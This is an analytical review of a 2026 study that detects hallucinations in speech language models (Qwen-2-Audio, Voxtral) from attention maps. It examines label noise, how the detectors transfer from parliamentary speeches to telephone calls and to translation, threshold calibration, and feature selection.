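In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) trained detectors on the attention weights of Qwen-2-Audio and of Voxtral-3B, a speech language model from Mistral. Each layer has several attention heads, and at each step a head divides a total weight of 1 among the audio tokens, the instruction and the text written so far.

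The first feature, the audio ratio, compares the weight on the recording with the weight on the model's own text:

$$\text{audio ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{audio}}}{A_{\text{audio}} + A_{\text{text so far}}}$$

If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the audio, 0.2 on the text so far and 0.2 on the instruction, the ratio is 0.75. A low ratio in a head that normally follows the audio could mean that the model is continuing its own text instead of transcribing.

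Audio consistency is the correlation between an attention head's attention to the audio at one step and at the next. During normal transcription, the attention of some heads moves steadily through the recording as the words appear. In one hallucinated transcript, the attention of such a head stayed near the beginning, which raises the correlation. The measure is less useful for heads that always focus on the beginning.

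The last two features, audio entropy and text entropy, measure how widely a head spreads its attention over the recording and the text, respectively.

Waldendorf and colleagues averaged each feature over all steps of an output, which gave one number per head and feature, or 4,096 numbers for Qwen and 3,840 for Voxtral. They then used logistic regression to convert these numbers into a probability of hallucination. Averaging probably suits this task because an invented transcript often continues for many tokens. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that averaging Whisper's internal states over the transcript worked better than taking their maximum, and that the best probe had an AUROC of 0.82.

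The main untrained scores for comparison were the average entropy of the token probabilities and perplexity. Two untrained scores that use attention generally did worse. Waldendorf and colleagues didn't test semantic entropy or any other method that samples several outputs.

### What the labels count as a hallucination

Labelling every output by hand would have been expensive, so Waldendorf and colleagues used a rule. An output counts as a hallucination if

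$$\text{word error rate} + \text{semantic score} > 0.7$$

They chose the threshold using 1,950 hand-checked outputs, 142 of which were hallucinations. The rule had a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 0.443, so it would find about 63 of the 142 and wrongly label about one other output. The remaining 79 hallucinations would be labelled correct, so a detector that rightly flagged one of them would be scored as raising a false alarm. The true hallucination rate on this kind of speech is therefore roughly twice the labelled rate.

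The hand-checked outputs came from English and German speeches in VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings. The rule may be less precise on telephone calls, where utterances are often short and one wrong word adds a lot to the word error rate. For example, the transcript "in its hole" would count as a hallucination, because $0.33 + 0.66 = 0.99$. Some of the "hallucinations" in calls are therefore probably misheard words. This may favour token entropy, because a recogniser often gives similar probabilities to words that sound alike.

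Faulty reference transcripts also cause wrong labels. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) found likely reference errors in 40% of the English VoxPopuli test recordings. The references often leave out an opening "thank you". If a speaker says only "Thank you, Mr President" and the reference is "Mr President", a perfect transcript has a word error rate of 100% and counts as a hallucination.

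Such errors affect only about 3% of the words in the references, but the rule labels just 1.1% of English outputs as hallucinations, or about 20 recordings, so a handful of bad references could noticeably change the English results. The other three languages contribute most of the labelled hallucinations, and Lebryk and colleagues didn't check the references for those languages.

### From parliamentary speeches to telephone calls

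Waldendorf and colleagues trained their detectors on 40,000 VoxPopuli recordings in four languages and tested them on other VoxPopuli recordings and on CALLHOME, a collection of English telephone conversations. The table gives PR-AUC with hallucinations as the positive class.

| Detector | Qwen, speeches | Qwen, calls | Voxtral, speeches | Voxtral, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
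| Token entropy | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Trained, all features | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Trained, 300 features | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Trained, 99 features | not reported | not reported | 0.66 | 0.64 |

On the speeches, the trained detectors clearly did better than the untrained scores for both models, as trained confidence modules usually did on familiar recordings. On the calls, all of Qwen's trained detectors did worse than entropy and perplexity. Aggarwal and colleagues' module also did worse than softmax on several unfamiliar datasets, but Li and colleagues' estimator still did better on telephone calls.

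Qwen's detector with all features also flagged far too many calls. It flagged 3.6% of the speeches, close to the 3.3% labelled as hallucinations, but 76% of the calls, where 20.6% were labelled as hallucinations. It caught 96% of the hallucinations in the calls, but only 26% of the call outputs it flagged were hallucinations.

The higher hallucination rate doesn't explain this. A detector trained where hallucinations are rare should, if anything, flag too few when they become common, as Park and colleagues' estimator gave values that were too low after training on data with few errors. Attention probably looks different in calls even when the transcript is right, because people interrupt each other, hesitate and talk at the same time.

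Token entropy had the same problem to a lesser degree. It flagged 38% of outputs on Qwen's calls, also well above the true share, and 15.8% on Voxtral's calls, which happened to match the labelled rate.

### Did only the threshold fail?

Waldendorf and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to a badly placed threshold. They argue that the attention features must still contain useful information because the PR-AUC of Qwen's detectors was about the same on calls as on speeches. The features are still informative, since a PR-AUC of 0.61 is well above the chance level of 0.21. But hallucinations are six times as common in the calls, so an unchanged PR-AUC suggests that the ranking was worse there.

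The detector's results at its threshold on the speeches show how much the higher rate alone should have helped. It caught 57% of hallucinations and flagged about 1.8% of the other outputs. If it had kept these two rates on the calls, its precision would have risen from 0.52 to

$$\frac{0.206 \times 0.57}{0.206 \times 0.57 + 0.794 \times 0.018} \approx 0.89$$

In fact it flagged about 71% of the calls that were not hallucinated.

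We can make a similar estimate for the whole curve if we assume that the scores of hallucinated and other outputs follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the distributions then determines PR-AUC at any hallucination rate. The middle column below gives the PR-AUC each detector would have on the calls if it ranked outputs as well as it did on the speeches.

| Detector | PR-AUC, speeches | Calls, if ranking were unchanged | Calls, measured |
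|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, token entropy | 0.49 | about 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, trained, all features | 0.58 | about 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Voxtral, token entropy | 0.44 | about 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Voxtral, trained, 99 features | 0.66 | about 0.85 | 0.64 |

By this estimate, every detector ranked outputs worse on the calls, though entropy's ranking worsened less than that of the trained detectors. Entropy's PR-AUC is higher on the calls because hallucinations are more common there, although Waldendorf and colleagues write that untrained scores excel on noisy speech. The exact values depend on the assumption about the distributions, and the noisier labels on the calls may explain part of the drop in ranking quality.

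Comparing the detectors within the calls doesn't require that assumption. Perplexity and the trained detectors scored the same Qwen outputs, so the share of hallucinations was the same, and perplexity's PR-AUC was 0.08 higher. Neither a different threshold nor a monotonic recalibration can close that gap. A new threshold would stop the detector from flagging three-quarters of the calls, but a developer would still do better with perplexity.

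Waldendorf and colleagues also report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of outputs improves after removing those a detector ranks as most suspicious. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. For Qwen, the ratio was 0.51 on speeches and 0.53 on calls, and they cite this stability as further evidence that the ranking held up. However, they removed up to 10% of the speeches and up to 30% of the calls, so the two values aren't directly comparable. On the calls, perplexity again did better, with 0.61.

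### Fewer features, and a difference between models

Voxtral's detector with all 3,840 features was the best on speeches but did worse than entropy on calls. The training data contained only 1,178 examples of hallucinations, far fewer than the number of features. A regression with that many weights can easily pick up patterns that hold only in parliamentary recordings.

To find a smaller set of features, Waldendorf and colleagues trained a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They did this five times on different parts of the data and kept the features that had nonzero weights at least four times. Of the 99 that remained, 39 were audio ratios, 36 were audio consistencies, 20 were audio entropies and 4 were text entropies. The smaller detector scored 0.03 lower than the full one on speeches and 0.09 higher on calls, where it scored 0.64 and entropy scored 0.59.

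How the features are chosen seems to matter as well as how many there are. Another detector that used the 25 features of each type with the largest weights, 100 in all, reached 0.61 on calls, and one that used 100 audio ratios reached 0.58. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) also finds that a small set of features is enough. Its classifiers stopped improving at 50 to 100 features, though these came from Whisper's encoder rather than from attention weights.

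Using fewer features did not help Qwen's detector. Reducing the set from 4,096 to 300 lowered PR-AUC on calls from 0.61 to 0.59 and raised the share of flagged outputs to 79%. The benefit of a small set was therefore found in only one model, and these experiments do not show whether 99 carefully chosen features would have made Qwen's detector usable.

Whether the trained detector stays ahead of entropy on calls also depends on the model, partly because the size of its lead on speeches differed. On speeches, Voxtral's 99-feature detector led entropy by 0.22, while Qwen's best detectors led by only 0.09. Both models' detectors lost more ranking ability than entropy did when moved from speeches to calls.

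Even the 99-feature detector needed a new threshold. It flagged 30% of Voxtral's calls, almost twice the labelled rate of 15.8%. With the old threshold, its F1 was 0.53, slightly below token entropy's 0.55, even though it ranked the outputs better. Thresholds worked poorly on new recordings for both models. This agrees with the earlier speech experiments, in which estimators often needed recalibration on new data even when they still ranked outputs well.

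### From transcription to translation

The detectors did much worse when Waldendorf and colleagues tested them on translation after training them on transcription. Both models translated recorded sentences between English and German, French or Spanish. The worst 5% of translations, as scored by the automatic quality metric COMET, counted as hallucinations, so chance PR-AUC is 0.05.

| Detector | Qwen | Voxtral |
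|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Trained on transcription | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Trained on translation | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The transferred detectors flagged 90% of Qwen's translations and 84% of Voxtral's. Unlike on the calls, the untrained score beat the transferred detectors for both models, though it was also weak. Detectors trained on translation were much better than either, so attention contains information about bad translations. But at their thresholds, they caught less than 30% of the translations labelled as hallucinations.

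One likely cause is word order. A transcript follows the recording from beginning to end, so an attention head that jumps around may indicate an error. A German translation often has to put a verb at the end of the sentence, and the same jump is then correct. A regression trained on transcription would still count it as evidence of an error.

Waldendorf and colleagues found that the tasks shared 8% to 32% of their 50 most important heads, depending on the feature and the model. They conclude that the useful heads are largely specific to the task. However, two random sets of 50 heads from about 1,000 would share only about 5%, so the overlap is usually well above chance. It was highest for audio consistency, at 32% for Qwen and 26% for Voxtral. Several heads may also carry nearly the same information, in which case the regression could pick different heads for each task while relying on the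 same patterns.

The translation test differed from the transcription test in more than the task, because it used sentences read aloud instead of parliamentary speeches and took its labels from a different kind of score. It labelled the worst 5% of translations as hallucinations, however well the model translated, and these will include clumsy or incomplete translations that invent nothing. To find out how much of the failure comes from translation itself, researchers would need people to mark invented content in transcripts and translations of the same recordings.
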